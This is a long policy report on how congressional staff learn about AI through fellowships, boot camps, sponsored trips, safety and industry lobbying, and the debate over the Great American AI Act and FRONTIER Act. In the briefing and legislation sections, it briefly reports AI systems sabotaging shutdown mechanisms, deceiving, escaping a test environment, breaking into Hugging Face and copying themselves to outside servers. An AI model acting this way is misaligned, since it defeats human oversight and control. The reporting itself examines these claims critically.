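The best-documented case from the AAAS group is Wagstaff's own. She drew up a list of ideas for AI bills, and Senator Kelly gave feedback and set the priorities. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which Kelly and Rounds introduced on July 30, 2024. It would have the Commerce Department write a national strategy for AI literacy and run a multilingual campaign on what AI can and can't do, and how to protect personal data and avoid deception. Supporters reintroduced it in May 2025, combined with another education bill.

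The bill would urge consumers to be careful without requiring anything of technology companies, so a suspicious reader could see it as what those companies want their money to produce. But a literacy campaign is also an obvious first bill for a senator who wants a Republican co-sponsor, and Wagstaff's career was at NASA and in universities. Wagstaff illustrated the need for the bill with lawyers who had submitted court cases that a chatbot made up, and catastrophic risk doesn't seem to have been a factor.

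For Horizon, the main example is Banks's GAIN AI Act, introduced in August 2025, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones to buy the most advanced chips. Senators included it in their version of the annual defense bill, but it was not in the final law. Earlier, while the Horizon fellow was in his office, Banks's staff worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China.

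The Washington Examiner noted that many effective altruists support export controls on chips, and that Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions work "supporting export controls". Another fellow, at the Commerce Department, studied whether these controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks.

This may point to Horizon's influence, but Republicans who see China as a military threat want the same controls for their own reasons. The bill is easy to explain without any influence from effective altruism. Horizon's help may have mattered in the way Hall and Deardorff describe, by adding staff time for a senator who already wanted to act. The fellow could have improved the bill or sped it up without changing anyone's mind about AI.

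Horizon's placements in conservative offices are one of its best pieces of evidence against the charge of partisanship. By the Examiner's count, nine of its fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recruited fellows too. The Foundation for American Innovation has also hosted them.

Fellows' Republican ties are a weaker answer to the charge about catastrophic risk, because a loyal Republican can also think that AI might escape human control. Chip controls appeal both to people who fear China and to people who fear AI itself, so a fellow on the House select committee on China could write the same memo for either reason.

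TechCongress's placements are more informative because they show how much the office decides what a fellow works on. TechCongress's *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* describes Joe Putnik, a data scientist who went to the House Judiciary Committee under Jim Jordan. His AI work concerned free speech, government oversight and antitrust. Earlier fellows worked on accountability for algorithms with Wyden, a Democrat, and on a national privacy law with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican. Connor Sandagata, who served with Rounds, took a permanent job with Senator Cynthia Lummis that covers AI, export controls and permits for data centers. These offices assigned subjects other than extinction, whatever the fellows believed about it.

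The Senate's AI roadmap is another test of the October 2023 report. Three of the four senators who wrote the roadmap had a fellow paid with Open Philanthropy money. They could have put catastrophic risk at the center, but they were far more definite about money for innovation. Perhaps the section on AI risk would have been even thinner without the fellows, but if the fellows were trying to steer the roadmap, they had little success.

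There is also little sign that attention to catastrophic risks crowded out rules on present harms. Congress has done less about extreme risks than about ordinary ones, and the one significant restriction it has passed since then addresses a present harm, the sharing of intimate images without consent.

### What would settle the question

Evaluations published by Horizon's supporters mostly cover fellows' careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for potential donors, relied on interviews with several fellows and other people in Washington policy. It found that Horizon had placed every fellow so far and that all who had finished stayed in policy or public service. Horizon now puts the figure at over 90 percent. These are good results for a training program, but they also mean that any slant the fellows have will last longer than the fellowship. The evaluation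 didn't examine the fellows' effect on legislation.

TechCongress rightly warns against judging fellows by the laws passed, since very few fellows see a bill pass during their year. A better test would be whether the bills an office introduces, the letters it sends and the questions its member asks at hearings change after a fellow arrives. AAAS has far fewer fellows than openings, so the many offices that want a fellow but don't get one would make a reasonable comparison group.

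The result would still be distorted because the fellows who arrived chose their offices. The programs could fix this by using a lottery whenever a fellow likes two offices equally. If Horizon's host offices then paid more attention to loss of control and bioweapons, and TechCongress hosts with similar records didn't, that would support the critics. But with 15 congressional placements in about three years, only a very large effect could be distinguished from chance.

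An easier study would survey applicants about AI risk before anyone is selected, then compare the answers of those Horizon accepts, those it rejects, and applicants to the other programs. This would show whether any tilt in fellows' views comes from Horizon's selection or from who applies, but not whether a fellow's views affect a senator.

Offices could also publish each fellow's name, the subjects they work on and who pays them. Horizon already publishes profiles of its fellows and their accomplishments, where the Examiner found the references to export controls. But lobbying reports don't cover a donor's gift to a fellowship, so a reporter has to use other sources to find out who funded the person drafting an AI bill.

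Congress could avoid private donors by paying for fellows, and it has tried something similar. TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) credits Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen with creating a technology and national security fellowship, run jointly by the Pentagon and Congress, in the defense bill for 2020. That arrangement replaces a foundation's interests with those of a department that wants Congress to fund its programs. Zwetsloot himself told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution and that the government needs this expertise permanently in-house.

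## What are staff taught at boot camps and on sponsored trips?

Most offices have no technology fellow, so their aides learn about AI in short courses. Universities, think tanks and trade groups run these courses, which last from an hour to eight weeks and usually cost the office little.

### Stanford's boot camp

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) invites congressional staff to its campus for three days each summer. In 2023, 28 aides attended, including staff for Ted Lieu and for committees that deal with commerce and with China (Akin, *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford*, 2023).

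The 2026 boot camp ran from August 10 to 12, four weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The participants' booklet, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 15 panels, two laboratory visits and three evening talks.

| Day | Panels | Visit | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Human-centered AI; data; chips; safe and robust AI; governance | – | Economist Erik Brynjolfsson on jobs |
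| Tuesday | Health care; robotics; education; AI in government; the role of business | Robotics center | Jensen Huang of Nvidia, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and HAI's Fei-Fei Li on American-led innovation |
| Wednesday | Scientific discovery; energy; national security; law; AI agents | SLAC, a national laboratory | Former Stanford president John Hennessy and former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar on new developments |

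None of the 20 descriptions mentions mass casualties, biological weapons or people losing control of AI. Three of the panels come fairly close.

Monday's panel on risk covered "safety-critical systems such as driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft", and one of its two speakers had worked on software that keeps aircraft from colliding. Engineers can define a collision in advance and test for it, but Yoshua Bengio and Malo Bourgon warned senators in 2023 about a different and harder problem, systems whose goals nobody can reliably set or check.

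The governance panel covered government institutes that evaluate AI and laws that restrict how developers build models. The speakers included Rob Reich, who had spent a year advising the government's AI Safety Institute, and Deborah Raji, who had objected to licensing.

The panel on agents gave booking travel and refilling prescriptions as examples, and raised concerns about lost jobs, security flaws and "delegation of control". Its moderator had led a project that measures how well AI agents can hack, so the Hugging Face break-in may well have come up.

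The descriptions may also be out of date. They give the first day as Monday, August 11, but in 2026 that was a Tuesday. August 11 was the first day of the 2025 boot camp, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Stanford seems to have reused at least part of the older text, so the speakers could have said something quite different in August 2026.

Google had the strongest presence of any AI developer. A senior director at Google DeepMind spoke on the business panel, Hennessy chairs the board of Google's parent company, and another panelist spends part of his time at Google. The other two speakers on the business panel worked for investment firms. One runs AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz. Martin Casado, a partner at that firm, told senators in 2023 that predictions of doom rested on little or no data. One panelist used to work at Anthropic,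 but no speaker's biography lists a current job at OpenAI, Anthropic or METR, which investigated the break-in.

Stanford has a financial interest too. HAI's leaders told the aides in their welcome letter that American leadership in AI "requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". That may be true, but Stanford is one of the universities that would receive the money.

### Who went to Stanford

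Stanford expected 24 aides. Eleven worked for Democratic members, eight for Republican members, and the other five for committees or Republican policy groups.

Some staffers came from offices that will be important in any negotiation over an AI law. Jay Obernolte's aide was working on bills for a national framework, including preemption of state laws. Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, each had a staffer there. Other staffers covered health, energy or the federal budget, which helps explain why the program was so broad.

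Josh Hawley's aide was the only one whose biography mentions an interest in AI alignment and control. Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI the next month, but he had been questioning AI executives since 2023, so the boot camp probably did little to prompt it.

Lieu's office again sent a legislative assistant in 2026, one who had joined the office in September 2025. House staff turnover is high, so an office that always wants a trained aide on staff has to keep sending new people.

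### MIT's seminar

MIT ran a seminar for senior congressional staff, "The Future of AI", from March 31 to April 2, 2026. House aides who accept a trip must file the paperwork, so the public can see how MIT organized the seminar. The House Ethics Committee (2026) approved the trip for a policy assistant on the House Science Committee, who filed the invitation and agenda, and for an aide to Brian Jack, a Georgia Republican.

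The filings include hundreds of other names, but these are the people MIT invited. MIT said it was inviting only senior staff who worked on AI, although the list includes a legislative correspondent and a staff assistant, both junior jobs. MIT and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds scientific research, paid for flights and hotels.

The aides heard 13 talks and panels and took three tours, one of them of a fusion laboratory. Most of the speakers were MIT professors, and the others included an Air Force colonel and a magazine editor. Nobody from an AI company was on the agenda. The subjects were how the technology works, ethics, data and society, jobs, finance, the Air Force, national security, China, transportation, science, industry and schools.

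None of the sessions was about catastrophic risk. The closest was an 85-minute panel on national security, which covered how AI might increase threats to the United States. On the first afternoon, three professors also shared a 90-minute session for the aides on the strengths and limits of language models. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, has written with Stuart Russell about whether an AI system would let people switch it off. He is well qualified to explain loss of control, but the agenda doesn't show whether he raised it.

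MIT had set aside the last hour for the aides to discuss what they had learned and what else they needed to know. Then Delta moved their flight forward by 25 minutes, and MIT cut the discussion to half an hour.

Aides who can't leave Washington for three days can get a much shorter version. MIT (2026) advertised a one-hour briefing, "AI 101", in a House office building on April 17. Jacob Andreas, who had also taught the seminar's introduction, planned to explain how developers train models and give examples of how models fail.

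### The rules on sponsored travel

House rules bar registered lobbyists from paying for an aide's trip. A company that employs lobbyists can generally pay only for a trip with a single day of events. Universities are exempt from that limit, and a nonprofit that employs no lobbyists can also pay for longer trips.

The aide must get the Ethics Committee's approval in advance. MIT asked applicants to submit their paperwork by March 2, and the committee's letters are dated March 30, the day before the flight. Within 15 days of returning, the aide files two disclosure forms, one that she and her boss sign and one from the sponsor. If she files an annual financial statement, she must report travel expenses of more than $525 from any one source. She has to keep the records for the next three Congresses, or six years.

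Members follow similar rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation paid for Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, to fly to Miami in February 2025 and speak on a panel about regulating digital industries. She had to certify on a House form that the expenses were necessary and that the trip would not create the appearance of "using public office for private gain" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

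The committee checks who is paying and whether the trip relates to official duties. It doesn't require sponsors to invite anyone who disagrees with them.

### Trips with the industry

Trade groups can set up nonprofits to pay for trips on which aides hear mostly from companies. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the ITI Institute, a technology industry nonprofit, flew a dozen aides to Austin in spring or early summer 2026. The aides, some of whom worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws.

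Another group, the Innovative Future Collective, has paid for House and Senate staff to visit San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. Moore (2026) reported in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* that the group was full of lobbyists for companies such as OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. In January 2026 its guests toured an Amazon Web Services studio in New York.

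The software industry also runs trips, through Software.org, the foundation of the trade group BSA. *Software.org Leads Bicameral and Bipartisan Staff Trip to San Francisco* describes visits to Adobe, Autodesk, Atlassian, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP, which demonstrated their AI products. *Connecting the Dots* describes a later trip, on which committee and leadership staff spent three days on AI agents and other new technology. The central question was how policymakers could "enable innovation and adoption" while ensuring that companies develop the technology responsibly.

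An aide on such a trip can learn a lot about how a business uses AI. But a company that sells design software has little reason to discuss whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, and may not know much about that risk.

The AI Policy Leadership Network, which the Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors, takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Transformer reports that the network also holds dinners and sessions with experts, but doesn't name its funders. What members hear about catastrophe depends on which companies they visit. If they visit Anthropic, they will probably hear more about it than they would have at Stanford, but Anthropic also has its own bill to promote.

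### Evening and weekly courses

The R Street Institute, a right-of-center think tank, ran its second AI course for House and Senate staff in summer 2026, on six Thursday evenings from June 18 to July 23. Each evening began with drinks. The sample syllabus in R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* has sessions on:

- an introduction to AI
- state, federal and international rules
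- cybersecurity and national security
- elections, free speech and good governance
- energy
- public health

R Street describes the course as nonpartisan but promises a "market-oriented lens", with common themes such as the benefits of competition and the "pitfalls of picking winners and losers". Stating this slant is unusually candid and lets aides discount what they hear accordingly. Cyberattacks fit easily into the third session and engineered viruses could come up in the last, but no session is about loss of control. The discussions are off the record.

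The Foundation for American Innovation runs a course for conservatives working in Congress and the administration. It held a party for the first class in July 2025, after six weeks of meetings. The next summer's course lasted eight weeks and had 20 fellows and more than ten speakers. *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lists questions for the course, including what a conservative vision for AI policy looks like, how the core technologies work and "where are they headed". The last question could easily lead to a discussion of machines that are smarter than people, and aides who meet the same group every week for two months have time to debate it.

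The Foundation for American Innovation now advertises an eight-week course called the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, which is apparently its old course renamed, for the same audience. The new name more likely comes from the Trump administration, which has started calling AI "superintelligence", than from a focus on catastrophic risk.

R Street's page doesn't list who pays for its course, and Transformer doesn't identify the donors behind the foundation's course. Participants stay in Washington, so they have no travel forms to file. As a result, outsiders can find out more about MIT's three-day program in Cambridge than about a twelve-hour discussion course held a few blocks from the Capitol.

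### Using the tools

Aides also learn by using AI at work. House staff may use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. The Senate has approved all of these except Claude. Each member sets their office's policy, and some have banned AI completely, according to Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonpartisan nonprofit made up mostly of former congressional staff.

In an interview in *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews 2026), Wilson said that the IT offices had approved AI tools but provided little training. POPVOX visits one office at a time instead of holding a big briefing, because staff are often too embarrassed to ask basic questions in front of other offices. The trainers start with the rules and then show how different models answer the same request. Wilson met staffers in 2026 who had never typed a prompt. Early on, one of the most common uses was thinking up acronyms for bills.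 Staff also use the tools to explain complicated policy in plain language and to translate information about federal help for constituents.

Practice with a chatbot teaches staff to distrust its facts, which is useful when writing a hearing memo, but it is a poor way to judge whether AI poses catastrophic risks. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a court case may conclude that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous. But she is using a version with safeguards, mostly for short writing tasks. Using the office chatbot would not have shown her how well Claude Mythos could hack, for example, because Anthropic restricted access to that model.

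### A test case from September

On September 29 Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill on incident reporting and early access to frontier models. Suppose a senator had asked an aide that morning whether to support it.

A staffer who attended Stanford's August program could probably explain what a government testing institute does and name a few scholars to call. A graduate of MIT's program would know how developers train the models and have a professor's phone number. Someone who took R Street's course would be ready to argue that new rules might protect large companies from competitors.

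Judging by the published programs, none of these aides was sure to have heard how a lab tests a model for dangerous abilities, how agents could escape such a test, or why experts disagree about whether this will get worse. Those are the subjects of the bill. An aide who took the Foundation for American Innovation's course might have heard about them, but only conservatives can apply.

Stanford's three-day program included an hour on robotics and a separate visit to the robots, and it could also have included an hour on loss of control with Russell and a skeptic such as Hodan Omaar. The organizers could reasonably answer that the program has to serve aides who work on hospitals and schools, and that many researchers consider loss of control speculative. But hosting both speakers would not have required Stanford to take a side, and 24 aides would have heard the disagreement directly.

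Aides who start in January will have trouble getting any of this training quickly. Stanford's boot camp is in the summer, MIT held its last seminar in the spring, and the Foundation for American Innovation has already closed applications for its winter class.

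## What do safety groups and industry advocates tell the same offices?

Aides who missed the boot camps can still get a half-hour lesson on catastrophic risk from safety advocates, who will come to their offices. Trade associations and investors visit the same aides to argue that most rules on AI development would do more harm than good. Each side also has allied political committees, and the two largest networks spent more than $110 million on this year's elections.

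### The safety groups

ControlAI, a nonprofit that began by briefing British legislators, makes the bluntest case. It wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. It doesn't support policies that fail to address the risk of extinction, including moratoriums on data centers. By its own count, ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, most of them probably staff, and helped people send their representatives more than 195,000 messages. In March, ControlAI (2026) reported briefing more than 90 congressional offices.

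Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants federal safety rules for the largest developers, but it also wants states to keep their power to regulate AI. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP.

Other groups' positions fall between audits and a ban, and some have changed. In its response to the Senate's AI roadmap, the Future of Life Institute (2024) called for licenses for the most advanced systems and auditors with authority to block a release. It has since gathered more than 136,000 signatures on a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the nonprofit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Sam Altman signed. The fund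 and Encode, which began as a youth group, sponsored the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network has told Congress that the race to superintelligence might require a treaty.

PauseAI US wants a pause, and Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, modeled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and thinks a halt would give Congress time to write a good law.

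These groups share a fear of catastrophe but want different laws, and an aide could easily miss the difference. She will probably judge which of them is reasonable by how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. If the chance of extinction is one in ten, an audit twice a year looks far too weak. If it is one in ten thousand, an audit might still be worth the money, but a worldwide ban looks far too strict.

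### One safety briefing, minute by minute

*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) consists of a four-page handout and a crib sheet for the speaker, the *Meeting Cheat Sheet*. Torres prepared both for meetings with congressional offices, using material from ControlAI and PauseAI. He marked the crib sheet as not for distribution, but anyone can download it from his website.

| Minutes | What the speaker does |
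|---|---|
| 0–2 | Thanks the office and establishes credibility |
| 2–7 | Shows who is worried, using the list of people who signed the extinction statement |
| 7–14 | Explains that developers "grow" AI instead of building it, that labs are racing, and that nobody can guarantee safety |
| 14–22 | Turns to solutions, starting with public support for them |
| 22–30 | Takes questions, makes the request and asks for introductions to colleagues |

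Torres advises speakers to open with the experts who are worried rather than with their own claims or with doom, and to watch what the aide writes down.

The best evidence in the meeting is the list of more than 695 people who signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They include Altman, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Bill Gates, so an aide can't dismiss the worry as a fringe idea. But the statement doesn't call for a ban, and Altman doesn't support one.

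The handout (Torres 2026, in *AI Safety Briefing*) gives examples of models misbehaving. Palisade Research found that an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests. A study funded by the British government found 698 incidents of deception or covert action in more than 180,000 transcripts. An early version of Claude Mythos escaped from a secured test environment and posted details of the method on public websites.

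Torres says nobody instructed or trained the systems to behave as they do in his examples. That is a strong claim, and an aide has reason to ask about each test. In the Mythos case, Torres says nobody asked the model to post the details, but he doesn't say whether the testers had told it to try to escape. He also gives no rate for the 698 incidents, which work out to about one for every 260 transcripts.

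He also lists AI that can help people without specialist training produce known biological weapons. The handout doesn't mention Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit for novices.

The crib sheet has replies to eleven objections, and some of the replies are sensible. If a staffer thinks Congress has more urgent problems, the speaker answers that treaties and regulators take years to set up. If she points out that Congress couldn't even regulate social media, the speaker agrees and argues that this is what happens when lawmakers wait until a product is widely used.

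Torres answers the objection that "experts disagree" by saying that they disagree about how large the risk is, from 10 to 50 percent, and that "even the floor is 10%". That floor is wrong, since Stuart Russell reported that several participants in the Senate's doomsday forum put the risk at zero. A legislator who repeated the 10 percent floor at a hearing with Martin Casado would look foolish. The error also undermines Torres's main analogy, that nobody would board an airplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

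On China, the speaker is supposed to say that everyone loses if any country builds a superintelligence it can't control, and to cite the START nuclear treaties and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The shared-danger argument is reasonable if China's leaders believe it. The precedents are less reassuring, because inspectors could count missiles, while a training run looks much like other data center work. Torres proposes tracking advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers.

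At the end, the speaker makes three requests:

1. The office should ask for a classified briefing from the Director of National Intelligence and another from ControlAI.
2. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security should treat the development of superintelligence as a national security threat and use their existing powers to prohibit it.
3. The United States should support a treaty banning superintelligence until someone proves it safe, with an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

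An aide can arrange the briefings in an afternoon. The other requests depend mostly on the president, who negotiates treaties and directs the agencies. Existing powers are probably not enough, either. When the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal analysis from a safety perspective, described the authority as potentially questionable and not designed for frontier AI.

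To encourage speakers, Torres cites ControlAI's experience in "140+ congressional briefings", after which one in three lawmakers took a public stance. The one-in-three figure may well describe British lawmakers. It comes from Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, and *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the earlier version of her lessons, is about members of the UK's parliaments. The figure is a poor guide to how many senators will take a public stance.

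In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which is close to what ControlAI has requested. But when Irwin (2026) asked around the Capitol that week whether Congress would respond to the summer's break-ins, the usual answer was "I'll tell you if I have something", which she took to mean no (*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

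Some groups use a quieter tone than Torres. The Federation of American Scientists worked with the Future of Life Institute on *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for policymakers. It begins with the benefits of AI for forecasting and government work, then describes AI as worsening existing dangers such as cyberattacks and the spread of biological and nuclear weapons. A defense aide could use that in a memo without explaining superintelligence to her boss.

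### What the industry's advocates say

Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, claim to speak for startups, or "Little Tech". They laid out the firm's lobbying pitch in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a conversation recorded after the White House published its ideas for AI legislation in March.

McCune and Perault start with the volume of legislation. McCune says state legislators have introduced thousands of AI bills and members of Congress hundreds. He thinks some of the bills aren't well thought through and points out that nobody knows where the technology is headed.

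They expect questions about children, jobs and data centers. Perault supports criminal penalties for people who use AI to exploit minors but opposes banning chatbots for everyone under 18, because teenagers will need to know how to use them. On jobs, he argues that new technology has usually helped workers overall, and he wants retraining for those it displaces. On data centers, McCune says that developers should supply their own power and that the buildings bring in tax revenue for schools.

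They ask Congress to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. They like the White House proposal, which McCune sums up as children, communities, copyright and censorship. That list doesn't include catastrophic risk, and Perault was pleased that the proposal contained few rules on development.

He uses fraud as an example. Requiring a company to write an impact assessment probably won't stop a swindler, but a law that punishes swindlers who use AI might. He is right about fraud, but the approach works much less well for catastrophes, because punishing someone who has already released a virus comes too late. The approach also assumes that a person misused the model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved, so a law on harmful use would have left nobody obvious to punish except the developer.

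McCune also objects on competition grounds. He describes a system in which the ten largest labs design their own tests and a regulator approves them, so a startup would have to meet standards its rivals wrote. Critics made much the same objection to Altman's licensing plan in 2023.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, emphasizes competition with China. Patrick Hedger, its policy director, argued in 2025 that the United States can't lead if "overwhelming red tape" ties up innovators, and that it must not lose the AI race (NetChoice). This is a serious objection to Irreplaceable's plan, because an American halt would let Chinese labs catch up unless they stopped too. It is a much weaker objection to what ARI wants, because a lab that already tests its models wouldn't lose much time by showing an auditor the results.

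TechNet, a network of technology executives, wants national rules that avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". Conflicting laws would be a real problem for a company that had to train its model differently for California and Texas, but such conflicts are mostly hypothetical so far on frontier safety. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on severe risks, and Bullock finds their transparency requirements substantially identical.

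### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock, who works on severe risks from AI, judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. Many safety groups still opposed it, and trade associations that usually resist such rules welcomed it, but the two sides were mostly reacting to different clauses.

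**Section 111**, on transparency, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. According to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

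Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. Hedger objected that the draft's data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office shows that developers could redact trade secrets from what they publish. That answers part of Hedger's concern, though the auditors would still see the secrets.

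Bullock thought the clause would improve on state law because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the documents. He noted that xAI complies with California's law by publishing only a general description of its safety practices.

Section 112 would require large developers to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office. The auditors would check twice a year whether a developer followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. NetChoice called this an "aggressive auditing regime". Steinhauser thought having no auditors would be riskier, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

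Bullock's complaint was nearly the opposite of NetChoice's. Under the draft, the government could punish a developer for hiding records or refusing to hire an auditor, but it isn't clear what happens if the auditor finds the safeguards inadequate. He did think federal licensing would help with another weakness. Because developers pay their own auditors, the auditors would compete to be the least demanding if there were no regulator.

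Not all of industry's allies opposed audits. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, supported licensed auditors (Maldonado 2026, *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*).

Section 113 of the draft, on whistleblowers, would protect employees who report a violation of federal AI law. Bullock pointed out that a dangerous project can be legal. Suppose an engineer sees a model repeatedly trying to copy itself to an outside server, and her managers decide to release it anyway. If no federal law forbids that, the clause wouldn't protect her when she reports it to the government. Bullock preferred a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, that would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers.

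Section 121 of the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would leave in place state laws on the use of AI and laws that apply to everyone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, argued that fifty different sets of rules would make the country fall behind China (Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

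Carson called the clause a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, and joined other groups in collecting thousands of petition signatures there. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter of opposition (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, for ARI). Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized another letter from over 130 organizations. The organizations listed provisions they liked, but called the ban on state laws the heart of the proposal and the rest "wrapping" (Check My Ads, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*).

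The two sides were partly arguing about what the words meant. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and a few others, such as a California rule on disclosing training data. If the draft federalized only those laws, Congress would be replacing state safety rules with stronger federal ones, which Bullock considered a reasonable deal.

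He doubted that the courts would stop there. No existing law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and judges have tended to look at what a state law does rather than its wording. California once banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already covered. Similarly, if a state required chatbots to be safe for children, a company might be able to comply only by retraining its model. Retraining is "development" under the draft, so the courts might strike down that law too.

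Bullock worried even more about laws that states haven't written yet. States have passed AI laws more easily than Congress has, and three years is a long time in this field. He concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

The opponents still overstated their case. The state legislators wrote that the draft had no federal framework to replace state protections. That is fair for child safety, but for frontier models the draft included audits, fines and mandatory reports. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project claimed that the draft traded away state laws "for nothing in return", which is wrong for the same reason.

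Obernolte, Trahan and the draft's other four backers introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers developers based on their spending on AI research, not their revenue. Its national standard is limited to transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, which is much closer to the trade Bullock had recommended. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

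TechNet welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called it an improvement that still needed critical changes. According to ARI, the government could halt a deployment, but a lab with a strong incentive to release a risky model would make the initial decision. The House sent the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending.

### Election money

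Andreessen Horowitz also helps fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began in August 2025. The network raised $125 million in the second half of that year, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Its largest donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. Its arm Think Big supports Democratic candidates, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, buys advertisements on legislation and doesn't have to disclose its donors. It launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy (Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*).

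Public First, which Carson co-founded and Anthropic helps fund, is the main rival network. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
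| Candidates backed | 48, of whom 41 won | 17, of whom 10 won |
| New York's 12th District | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI safety, lost the Democratic primary in June, and legislators thinking of sponsoring a similar bill could take that as a warning. Haworth told Wired that the network wanted to "intimidate" members into avoiding AI safety altogether, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

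The threat looked weaker by November. Leading the Future's high success rate comes partly from backing candidates in safe seats, many with little record on AI. It spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina. The Intercept found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI committees went to contested general election races (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)). Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. Bores told The Intercept that the spending on his race had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

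Critics also accuse the industry of buying Obernolte's support. The watchdog Revolving Door Project notes that American Mission spent $259,682 supporting him before his June primary, which was two days before he released the draft. Obernolte had supported overriding state AI laws since at least the previous summer, so despite how the timing looks, American Mission was probably rewarding an ally, much as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict. His draft still included the audits that NetChoice disliked.

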